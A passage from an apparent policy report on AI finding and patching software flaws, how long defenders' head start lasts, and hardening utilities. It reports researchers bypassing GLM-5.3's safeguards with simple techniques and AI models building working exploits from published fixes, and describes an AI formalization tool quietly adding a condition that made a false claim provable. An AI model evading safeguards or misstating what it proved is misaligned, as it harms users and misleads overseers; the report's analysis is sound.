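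That is a far better result than curl's, but the test covered only findings rated high or critical, and security testers judged them, whereas the curl project judged its findings itself. Curl is also a single, heavily examined project and may not be typical. The service clearly moves work from Anthropic to the maintainers, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports. It is a poor fit for projects whose maintainers have the least spare time, which may well have the most unrepaired flaws.

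GitHub, which hosts the code of most open-source projects, piloted the opposite approach with its owner, Microsoft. They used a system codenamed MDASH, in which several AI models look for flaws together. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), some of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest. The pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. Wolf and Cochran described the pilot in November in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

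KIberblick, a German site that runs a small scanning project, also credits careful checking. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, each with evidence that a maintainer could follow, and says that 80% now have fixes. It averages eight reports per project and Glasswing averages between seven and eight, so volume alone can't explain the difference, although some projects, like curl, receive many more than the average. KIberblick has an interest in its own method, and 15 projects is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that an hour of checking before a report goes out saves more than an hour afterwards.

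Companies have started to fund open-source security. Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to it in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in computing credits and funding, partly for training, along with work on GitHub's reporting tools to cut down on poor reports. But credits pay for computing, and maintainers mostly lack time.

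### Can a model write the patch too?

If maintainers have no time to write patches, AI could write them. Through Project Daybreak, which made headlines in June 2026, OpenAI and several partners set out to "Patch the Planet" by using AI to repair software as well as examine it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, doubted that the patches would be good enough. They tested AI-written patches in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, which also uses two patches from OpenAI's program as a case study in the limits of automated repair.

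The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. All had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. They were also hard to fix, and the maintainers had needed to change several files, functions or paths through the code.

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each in a version for approved security work. They worked in three modes: writing the patch in a single attempt, revising it with the help of an automatic check, and exploring freely. The researchers combined each mode with nine sets of instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw, and ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 6,480 attempts. They excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official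 fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a clean fix more than 67% of the time. Accurate guidance raised the rate only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. They blocked the known route to a weak spot in the program but didn't fix the weak spot, so another route might still reach it.

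These rates don't describe AI patching in general. The researchers deliberately picked difficult flaws and fed the models some false information. They also had the two models grade the patches, and people mainly reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. Critics told 1Password that its limits on cost and tools had held the models back, and the company has since acknowledged that they may have. The test did not include Mythos Preview. The researchers also expect any comparison between the two models to go out of date within months.

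DARPA's much higher figure of 80% counts a flaw as patched if any one of seven systems succeeded, while the 26% is the success rate across all attempts. A team that can make many attempts and recognize the good one therefore has a much better than 26% chance of fixing a flaw. Each attempt, including the automatic checks, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at the average success rate a clean fix costs about $8 to $11 to produce. For each clean fix there are about three wrong or incomplete ones, and somebody who knows the code has to tell them apart.

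Better checking would therefore help more than making patches easier to produce. Anthropic advised 1Password to test a patch by running the program instead of just reading the code, and to leave the final decision to experts for now. For some kinds of software, machine-checked proofs may eventually replace part of the experts' judgment.

### Owners who repair their own code

The delays shrink when the finder, the maintainer and the owner all work for the same organization. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The older model had found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

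Firefox is open source, like the projects that are falling behind. The difference is that Mozilla has its own engineers, who can decide at short notice to spend a week on security without anyone outside having to persuade them.

Companies that repair private code report similar speed. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that scans code a company selects from its own codebase. The tool explains each suspected flaw, rates the confidence of each finding, and drafts patch instructions for an engineer to work through. In the first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By contrast, Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects for a few months by May 22, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code.

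The comparison is suggestive at best. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the customers found but left unfixed, so nobody can calculate a rate to compare with the 14% for open source. It also doesn't say how serious the 2,100 were, and many may have been routine. Accepting a patch doesn't necessarily remove the flaw either, as the 1Password results show. Mozilla's figure is more convincing because its engineers dealt with a defined set of flaws and put the fixes into a release that people could install.

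Large suppliers are also releasing more fixes. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft told its customers to expect larger batches for some time. Microsoft's security team says MDASH lets it search the deepest layers of Windows more widely and deeply than it could before. Every Windows customer gains from the resulting fixes, including customers in rival countries. This is the same kind of spillover as in the burglary examples, except that customers must install the fixes to benefit.

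### Getting the fix onto the machine

Even after maintainers accept a patch, it may reach users late or never. It may sit in the project's working code for weeks until the next official release. Some users run older versions that never receive it, and others own devices whose manufacturers have stopped issuing updates. On its dashboard, Anthropic defines a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean many people have installed it. Under its glossary, a patch need only have "landed", which could mean that it is in the code but not yet released. None of the totals for Glasswing measures how many machines are safer.

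Writing a patch is a best-shot effort, since one good fix can serve everybody who uses the software. But each installation protects only one copy, so a hospital's copy stays vulnerable until the patch is installed there.

The hospital can scan and patch its own code, such as the scripts that move patient records between departments, without waiting for anybody. It can start scanning today, and if a proposed patch breaks something, its own staff will notice and can undo the change. It needs at least one person who understands the code well enough to reject a bad patch, and for a small hospital, finding that person may be harder than paying for the scan.

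How quickly a hospital installs updates also matters. If it takes three months to install a fix that took a maintainer two weeks to write, better AI bug-finding won't help it much during those three months. The hospital can shorten this delay by keeping a list of the software it runs, testing updates automatically and agreeing in advance on times when equipment may go offline. As suppliers issue larger batches of updates, a hospital that doesn't do this will fall further behind.

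Software that other people write falls between the two. If it is open source, the hospital can apply a fix to its own copy before the official release, but it has to redo that work whenever a new version arrives. If it is closed, only the supplier can change it. In the meantime, the hospital can make the flaw less useful to an intruder. Anthropic points to older precautions that don't depend on any patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and logs detailed enough to reveal a break-in.

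## How long does a defender's head start last?

Repairing software takes months, and repairs help most if finished before attackers have the same AI tools. A *head start* is the time during which defenders have an AI capability that attackers lack. With Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, defenders had a head start of just under five months. Whether that is long enough depends mostly on how many flaws the software has and how quickly people can fix them.

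### More searching helps attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio of attack spending to the defense spending it can overcome may change as both sides spend more, even if neither outspends the other. People often treat this ratio as fixed, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good.

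They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D* of them, also at random. The defender has missed a share of (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are as follows when both sides search equally hard.

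| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws it can exploit. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has fixed so many that the attacker seldom finds one that still works. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better AI model has the same effect as a bigger budget, because both sides find more flaws for the same money.

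A head start lets the defender avoid the worst of the table's middle rows. If the defender has fixed 80 of the 100 flaws by the time the attacker finds 50, the attacker can expect 10 usable flaws, instead of the 25 it could expect if the defender had fixed only 50.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, since an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. The model supports his argument when the defender finds only a few flaws. Fixing one flaw in 100 reduces the number the attacker finds by just 1%. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find more of the same flaws than people working separately would, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender.

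More spending doesn't eventually favor defense in every kind of conflict. In a simple model of missiles fired at a ship, doubling both the attacker's missiles and the defender's interceptors doubles the number of hits. The defender would need a solid wall of interceptors to reverse this, and the interceptors would probably get in each other's way first.

### Can a defender run out of flaws to fix?

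A defender can reach the bottom rows of the table only if the number of flaws is finite, fixes reach the machines at risk, and new code adds few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes all three conditions.

The best evidence on whether flaws run out comes from Firefox. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in one version of the browser. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." In November OpenAI announced that another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

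The lower number could mean that the stock of flaws is shrinking. But GPT-6 Cyber may have found flaws that Mythos Preview couldn't, in which case the stock is larger than it looked in spring. Firefox's code also changed in the meantime, so some of the 81 may be new. Running both models on the same old version of Firefox would help distinguish between these explanations.

Defenders only have to find the flaws that attackers' tools can find. If attackers are six months behind, defenders can concentrate on the flaws a model from six months ago would find. They would have to repeat the work for each new generation of models, but each round would be finite.

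Defenders are weaker at getting fixes installed. Even Mozilla, which can send updates straight to its users, normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some people are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A hospital that is slow to update its equipment stays in the table's upper rows, no matter how many flaws its suppliers have fixed.

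The premise about new code is the hardest to test. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities from the start of 2026 to early November. But that count measures how fast people report flaws, not how fast programmers create them, and reports can come years later. One bug that Mozilla fixed this spring was 20 years old. AI could lower the rate of new flaws, because programmers can use it to check code before release, or raise it, because AI-written patches can add flaws, as 1Password's test showed. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws, and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

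### Using the interval

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the limited time before widely available models catch up with the best ones. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that the first model with a given ability is very expensive to build, but the price of matching it falls quickly. A government that wants to limit who can build the most advanced models can track the largest computing clusters. If it wants to keep one particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from everybody else, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner wrote that an ability often gets from a world-class cluster to a good gaming chip in a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects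 the research group's measurements, puts the delay at a year or less.

She therefore thinks that trying to deny access permanently would be ineffective and invasive, and would rather use the delay to prepare. Much of that preparation could be done without AI, such as training the staff of essential services or planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for such work to complement limits on what AI systems can do.

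Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of an ability, or researchers can forecast the ability earlier. With a good forecast, the buffer begins before the head start, because hospitals can prepare before any model has the ability.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how the same fall in costs affects the leading developers. When computing becomes more efficient, more people can afford a model as good as the previous best, but the biggest spenders can afford a better one. The leading developers therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and they can use the time before others catch up for defense.

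They also describe cases where this lead wouldn't help. The leader loses its advantage if a field reaches the point where more capable models perform hardly any better. In other fields, attack may be easier than defense. For example, even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Software is a more hopeful case because a repair, once installed, removes the flaw for every attacker.

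Restricted early access can turn a company's lead into a head start for defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No rival has to agree to this, though a government whose companies are left out may see it as a bid for advantage. The hospital is unlikely to be among the first users, so it benefits only if its suppliers get early access and fix the products it uses.

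### How far behind are attackers?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public about two months later, judging by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A defender's head start ends when attackers can use a similar model freely. A public release does not necessarily allow this, because a company can still block misuse of a model that runs on its own servers.

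GLM-5.3 appears to have been that model. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, considered the model so good at exploiting flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights at the end of August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build a complete *exploit*, a working method of attack, without human help. They got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers had already found that the safeguards of other open-weight models did little to prevent hacking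 tasks.

Five months can be too short to release and install a single fix. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on April 7 and the maintainers had taken the full 90 days, the fix would have appeared on July 6. A hospital that takes three months to install updates would have installed it in early October, more than a month after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

Several groups have measured the lag more broadly. Raschka measures how long before the release of an open-weight model's weights a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of general ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compares models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has its own index of hacking skills.

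| Who measured | What they compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For hacking, about half a year is a reasonable estimate. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Raschka's 64 days, the most alarming number in the table, covers general ability and leaves out models that companies kept private. Test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months when the test questions were public and 8 to 10 months when they were private.

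Open-weight models also do worse at long attacks than at single tasks. When US and British government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The hospital may therefore face exploits built with cheap open-weight models some time before such models can take over its whole network. AISI's simulated networks also have no staff fighting back, so a well-defended real network should be harder to attack.

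### Taking the hacking lessons out

The developer of an open-weight model can try to preserve defenders' head start by making the model worse at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%.

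The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because a model that is good at programming learns much of what it needs for hacking anyway. Moonshot also measured DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, at 85.7%, and an attacker can download that higher-scoring model instead. Moonshot can start holding back alone, but the effect depends on how many other developers do the same, since attackers can use the least careful developer's model.

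When a head start ends, defenders who never had access to the restricted models benefit too, because they can now use a similar one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks such defenses could stop millions of attacks. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The critic is probably right about the hospital in these examples, because its problem is slow installation.

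### A fix is also a clue

Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a fix can see what changed and try to work out what the flaw was. Finding the flaw this way used to take scarce expertise, which gave users some time to update. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much time users have now. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and setting up the experiment cost over $100,000 in total.

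For the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, and the model also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Firefox and Chrome both now send out updates every week, which is still a longer interval than two days.

Keeping source code secret provides only partial protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built complete exploits from eight of them. It also built eight from 18 patches for Firefox, which is open source.

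These times come from experiments, so they show what attackers could do rather than what they usually do. VulnCheck knows of very few attacks that use the flaws Anthropic found, so attackers don't seem to be exploiting every newly fixed flaw. Even so, the experiments weaken the case for long delays in installing fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents are making coordinated disclosure less effective because they can build exploits from small public clues. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which a maintainer can do without any rival's agreement.

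### An illustrative backlog

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose defenders have a head start of six months. Their AI tools find 1,000 real flaws a month, and maintainers can fix 400. The backlog grows by 600 a month, so 3,600 flaws are still open when attackers get the same tools. The second column shows the result if maintainers can fix 800 a month.

| | 400 fixes a month | 800 fixes a month |
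| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in six months | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Fixed in six months | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Found but still open | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Time to clear the backlog if findings then stop | 9 months | 6 weeks |

Doubling capacity cuts the backlog by two-thirds, but the backlog includes only the flaws that defenders have found. If the software contains 10,000 flaws in total, 7,600 remain at the lower capacity and 5,200 at the higher one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who then finds 1,000 flaws at random can use 760 of them in the first case and 520 in the second, or about a third fewer.

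A longer head start could have the same effect, but fixing 4,800 flaws at 400 a month would take a year, roughly twice the current lag in hacking skills. Better AI search wouldn't help, since maintainers already have more findings than they can handle.

Fixing the most serious flaws first could help a great deal. If 300 of each month's 1,000 findings are serious, maintainers who can fix 400 a month have time for all 300. This depends on ranking the findings correctly, and maintainers often disagree with Claude about which flaws are serious.

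If users take two months to install each fix, 800 published fixes are still uninstalled at the end of the head start at the lower capacity, and 1,600 at the higher one. Users still gain overall from the extra repairs, because they have installed 3,200 fixes instead of 1,600. But they also have twice as many unpatched flaws that attackers can find by studying the published fixes. At the higher capacity, a hospital that installs updates in one month instead of two has only 800 fixes left to install.

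## Can power, water and other essential systems be made hard to attack?

Even a hospital that installs every software update on time can't stay open for long without power and water. The utilities that supply these often run decades-old equipment, and foreign hackers have already broken into some of their networks. Utilities can make themselves much harder to disrupt without any rival's agreement, and some of the most useful measures don't involve AI. The main obstacles are the old equipment and a shortage of money.

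### Footholds for a future crisis

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam. According to their report, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the group had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

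The hackers did little once they were inside except study the networks and return from time to time to steal fresh passwords. This didn't look like ordinary spying. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services, and feared that it would do so in a crisis or war.

Most of the known break-ins were in office networks, which handle email and billing, among other things. A separate control network runs the pumps, valves and switches. In one confirmed case the hackers had moved into a control system and could have reached a second. The evidence of preparation is therefore strong, but it is less clear how many services the group could shut down.

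American authorities have tried to take away the attackers' tools, with limited success. They broke up a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide where its attacks came from, but the group built another (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). The new network uses a constantly changing set of hijacked devices, and the group has used it to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). In August 2026 federal authorities also disrupted a China-backed operation that had reached power companies and the Department of Energy (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

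A utility that shuts the hackers out doesn't need a Chinese promise to leave its network alone. Such a promise would be hard to rely on, because the hackers are good at hiding and the United States couldn't easily check whether China was keeping it. A promise made in calm times also might not survive a crisis in which access to the network became useful.

Making essential systems hard to attack is a form of *deterrence by denial*, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail or achieve little. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation, so the defender has to convince potential attackers that it would strike back and be able to identify whoever attacks. Denial requires neither, and the defenses still limit the damage if an attack happens anyway.

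Imperfect denial can also work. An attacker's foothold is useful only if it still works on the day of the crisis, and keeping it takes effort. At one victim, Volt Typhoon probably copied the main password database from three different servers over four years. Each time defenders change a password or close a route into the network, the attacker becomes less certain of being able to cut the power when planned.

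### Why control systems go unpatched

Volt Typhoon usually gets in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as firewalls and routers. In one case it probably got in through an unpatched firewall. A utility can replace an office firewall fairly easily, but the equipment behind it is harder to replace.

A controller that opens and closes valves may stay in service for 20 years or more, often long after its manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Even when an update exists, installing it may mean stopping the process, and a water plant can't close overnight. A bad update could also cause the outage it was meant to prevent. So utilities tend to wait until the vendor has confirmed that the update works with the rest of the plant, and then until the next planned shutdown. That wait can easily exceed the five months or so that defenders had before GLM-5.3 became available to attackers.

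Small utilities may also have no one responsible for security. CISA notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organizations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones or to important locations. A water company that supplies a military base is an attractive target even if it has few customers.

Meanwhile, Dragos (2026), which sells security for industrial equipment, counted 49% more ransomware groups able to reach control environments than a year earlier. Because patches arrive so slowly, utilities have a lot to gain from equipment with fewer flaws and from keeping attackers away from the flaws that remain.

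### Rewriting old code

Much basic software is written in C, a programming language that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the example of a program that reserves space for an eight-character password and, next to that space, stores whether the password was correct. Someone who types a much longer password can overwrite that result and get in.

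According to Wallach, roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory errors like this. A *memory-safe* language prevents them. The compiler for one such language, Rust, rejects any program that might make these errors, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. Rewriting a program in Rust can therefore remove these errors, including ones nobody has found yet.

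One industry estimate puts the cost of rewriting code by hand at $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. DARPA's TRACTOR program, which Wallach manages, is trying to automate the work. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the program aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer.

Six teams started in June 2025. When Wallach gave his talk in early 2026, the teams had been tested only on small programs written for the purpose, and he thought it was too early to name winners. An older tool can convert C into Rust, but much of its output is unsafe Rust that keeps the original bugs. Language models can do much better. Google's Gemini translated the password program perfectly and also handled a missing password correctly.

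Larger programs are harder to rewrite, partly because somebody has to show that the new version does the same job as the old. Old code often has few tests, and a plant may depend on an undocumented quirk. Wallach expects that teams will need strong evidence before they abandon their C code.

The best results so far come from people rewriting code gradually. Google has spent several years moving sensitive parts of Android to Rust, and Android now has substantially fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it still has some. Wallach would give priority to parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming files and messages. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of the published vulnerabilities in C and its close relative C++. A utility's supplier could replace those parsers first.

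A Rust program can still stop when it meets a case its programmer didn't expect, and an error of this kind led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. In a power grid, even a program stopping safely may be a serious problem. Rust also doesn't protect against stolen passwords, which are Volt Typhoon's main way of staying inside a network.

### What a proof guarantees

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that were tried.

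The property has to be stated exactly, in a *specification*. The specification for a water plant's controller might require that a tank's inlet and outlet valves are never open at the same time. A proof then shows that the controller's program can't break this rule, whatever readings its sensors send. The proof doesn't show that the tank will never overflow, because the specification doesn't cover overflowing.

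A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs a good task for AI, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People still have to read the specification, but not the proof.

Proving that software does exactly what its specification requires used to be extremely slow. The best-known example is seL4, a small *kernel* (the core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line.

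In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem reported a very different pace. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

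The team got most of its specifications from existing tests. Many libraries come with *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every possible input. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed check. It also patched some bugs it found along the way.

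This is a major advance, but each of the 123 results guarantees less than the seL4 proof does. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does its job correctly, while a no-crash guarantee mostly rules out certain failures. A library that unpacked every file incorrectly could still pass, unless the original test checked the contents. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, and only the parts of each library that the tests reach.

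A closer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines that Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT verified using AI agents in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, the total would be just over half a person-year. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

The researchers acknowledge two gaps in their theorem. First, it restricts what the system may print on the screen but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze forever would satisfy the theorem. Running xv6 showed that the system doesn't simply freeze, but a utility would want a proof that its controller keeps responding. Second, the theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

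### Where proofs can miss

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, which may not match the machine in the plant. Anthropic and Theorem modeled RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, but most people run these libraries on other types. The x86 processors in most servers and many desktop computers are much harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof for a complete program of a common kind on x86. One routine that compares two pieces of text took 316 instructions in the x86 version and 14 in the RISC-V version. The proof assumes the exact processor in the developers' test machine.

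The specification can be wrong as well. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate a false piece of algebra into a formal statement. The false claim was that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The checker would accept the proof, and only a careful reader would notice that it is worthless.

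AI models also make mistakes when they describe existing software. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading models wrote descriptions that were almost always valid in form but matched the code only about 46% of the time. Their company sells verification, so it benefits if customers worry about such errors, but the examples are convincing. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of the problem by working directly on the compiled program.

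Finally, attackers can go after whatever the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack a compression program that AI agents had written in the Lean language and proved correct. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it had found one in the underlying software that runs every Lean program. It could also crash the unverified part of the program that opens archive files. Verified software would still be a large improvement for a utility, because its defenders would have far less code to worry about.

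A formally verified software library protects a plant only after a vendor builds it into a product and the utility installs it. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor therefore recommends starting with widely used programs that have fewer than 200,000 lines of code and a concrete plan for getting the verified version adopted. New controllers could benefit within a few years, but those already installed mostly won't.

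### Keeping intruders away from the controls

A utility can protect an old controller by putting a barrier between the control network and the office network that allows only a few kinds of message through. The strictest kind of barrier is a device that physically lets data out of the control network but not in, so managers can see the water pressure but nobody can change it from outside. A flaw in a controller then matters much less, because an intruder in the office network cannot send it a command.

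Many utilities separate their office and control networks poorly. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 81% of the company's assessments found this problem. Dragos sells fixes for it, and its customers may not be typical, but CISA's findings are similar. Separation is also inconvenient because vendors want to service equipment remotely, and each connection for them is a possible way in for attackers. Of all the incidents Dragos has handled, 73% involved stolen credentials for remote connections or for the computers that link the two networks. The barrier between the networks therefore needs strong login checks, such as a physical security key, so that an intruder can't get through with just an employee's password.

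If an intruder gets past the barrier, the utility has to notice. Volt Typhoon makes this difficult by using tools that are already on the victim's computers, a technique known as *living off the land*, so software that looks for known malicious programs finds nothing. AI monitoring can learn what is normal for each account and machine, and raise an alarm when, for example, a billing clerk's account copies the password database. Control networks suit this approach because they do much the same thing every day.

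The difficulty is false alarms. If a network records a million events a day and the AI wrongly flags one in 10,000, somebody has to look into 100 false alarms a day. A small utility has nobody to do that. It could let the AI disconnect suspicious machines automatically, but then a false alarm could stop the plant. Attackers also try to blend in. Volt Typhoon seems to have avoided using some stolen passwords outside working hours for this reason.

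Even ordinary monitoring is often missing. Dragos found adequate monitoring of control networks in only 46% of its assessments, and in 56% of its penetration tests, the testers used tools already on the network without triggering an alert. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that CISA test teams took full control of two infrastructure operators' networks. One operator's security staff isolated affected computers within minutes, but the other operator never noticed the intrusion. Better AI would have helped the second operator only if someone had been there to respond.

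### Running the plant by hand

Some attacks will succeed anyway. CISA's acting chief calls major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026), and US strategy has shifted from preventing attacks toward recovering from them.

The most dependable precautions are old-fashioned. If staff can open valves by hand and read the pressure from a mechanical gauge, a hacker who disables the computers may disrupt a water utility for a week but won't cut off the city's water. Spare parts also matter because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace if the utility has to order one. These precautions work even against undiscovered flaws, and they help with deterrence by denial because they reduce what an attacker can hope to achieve.

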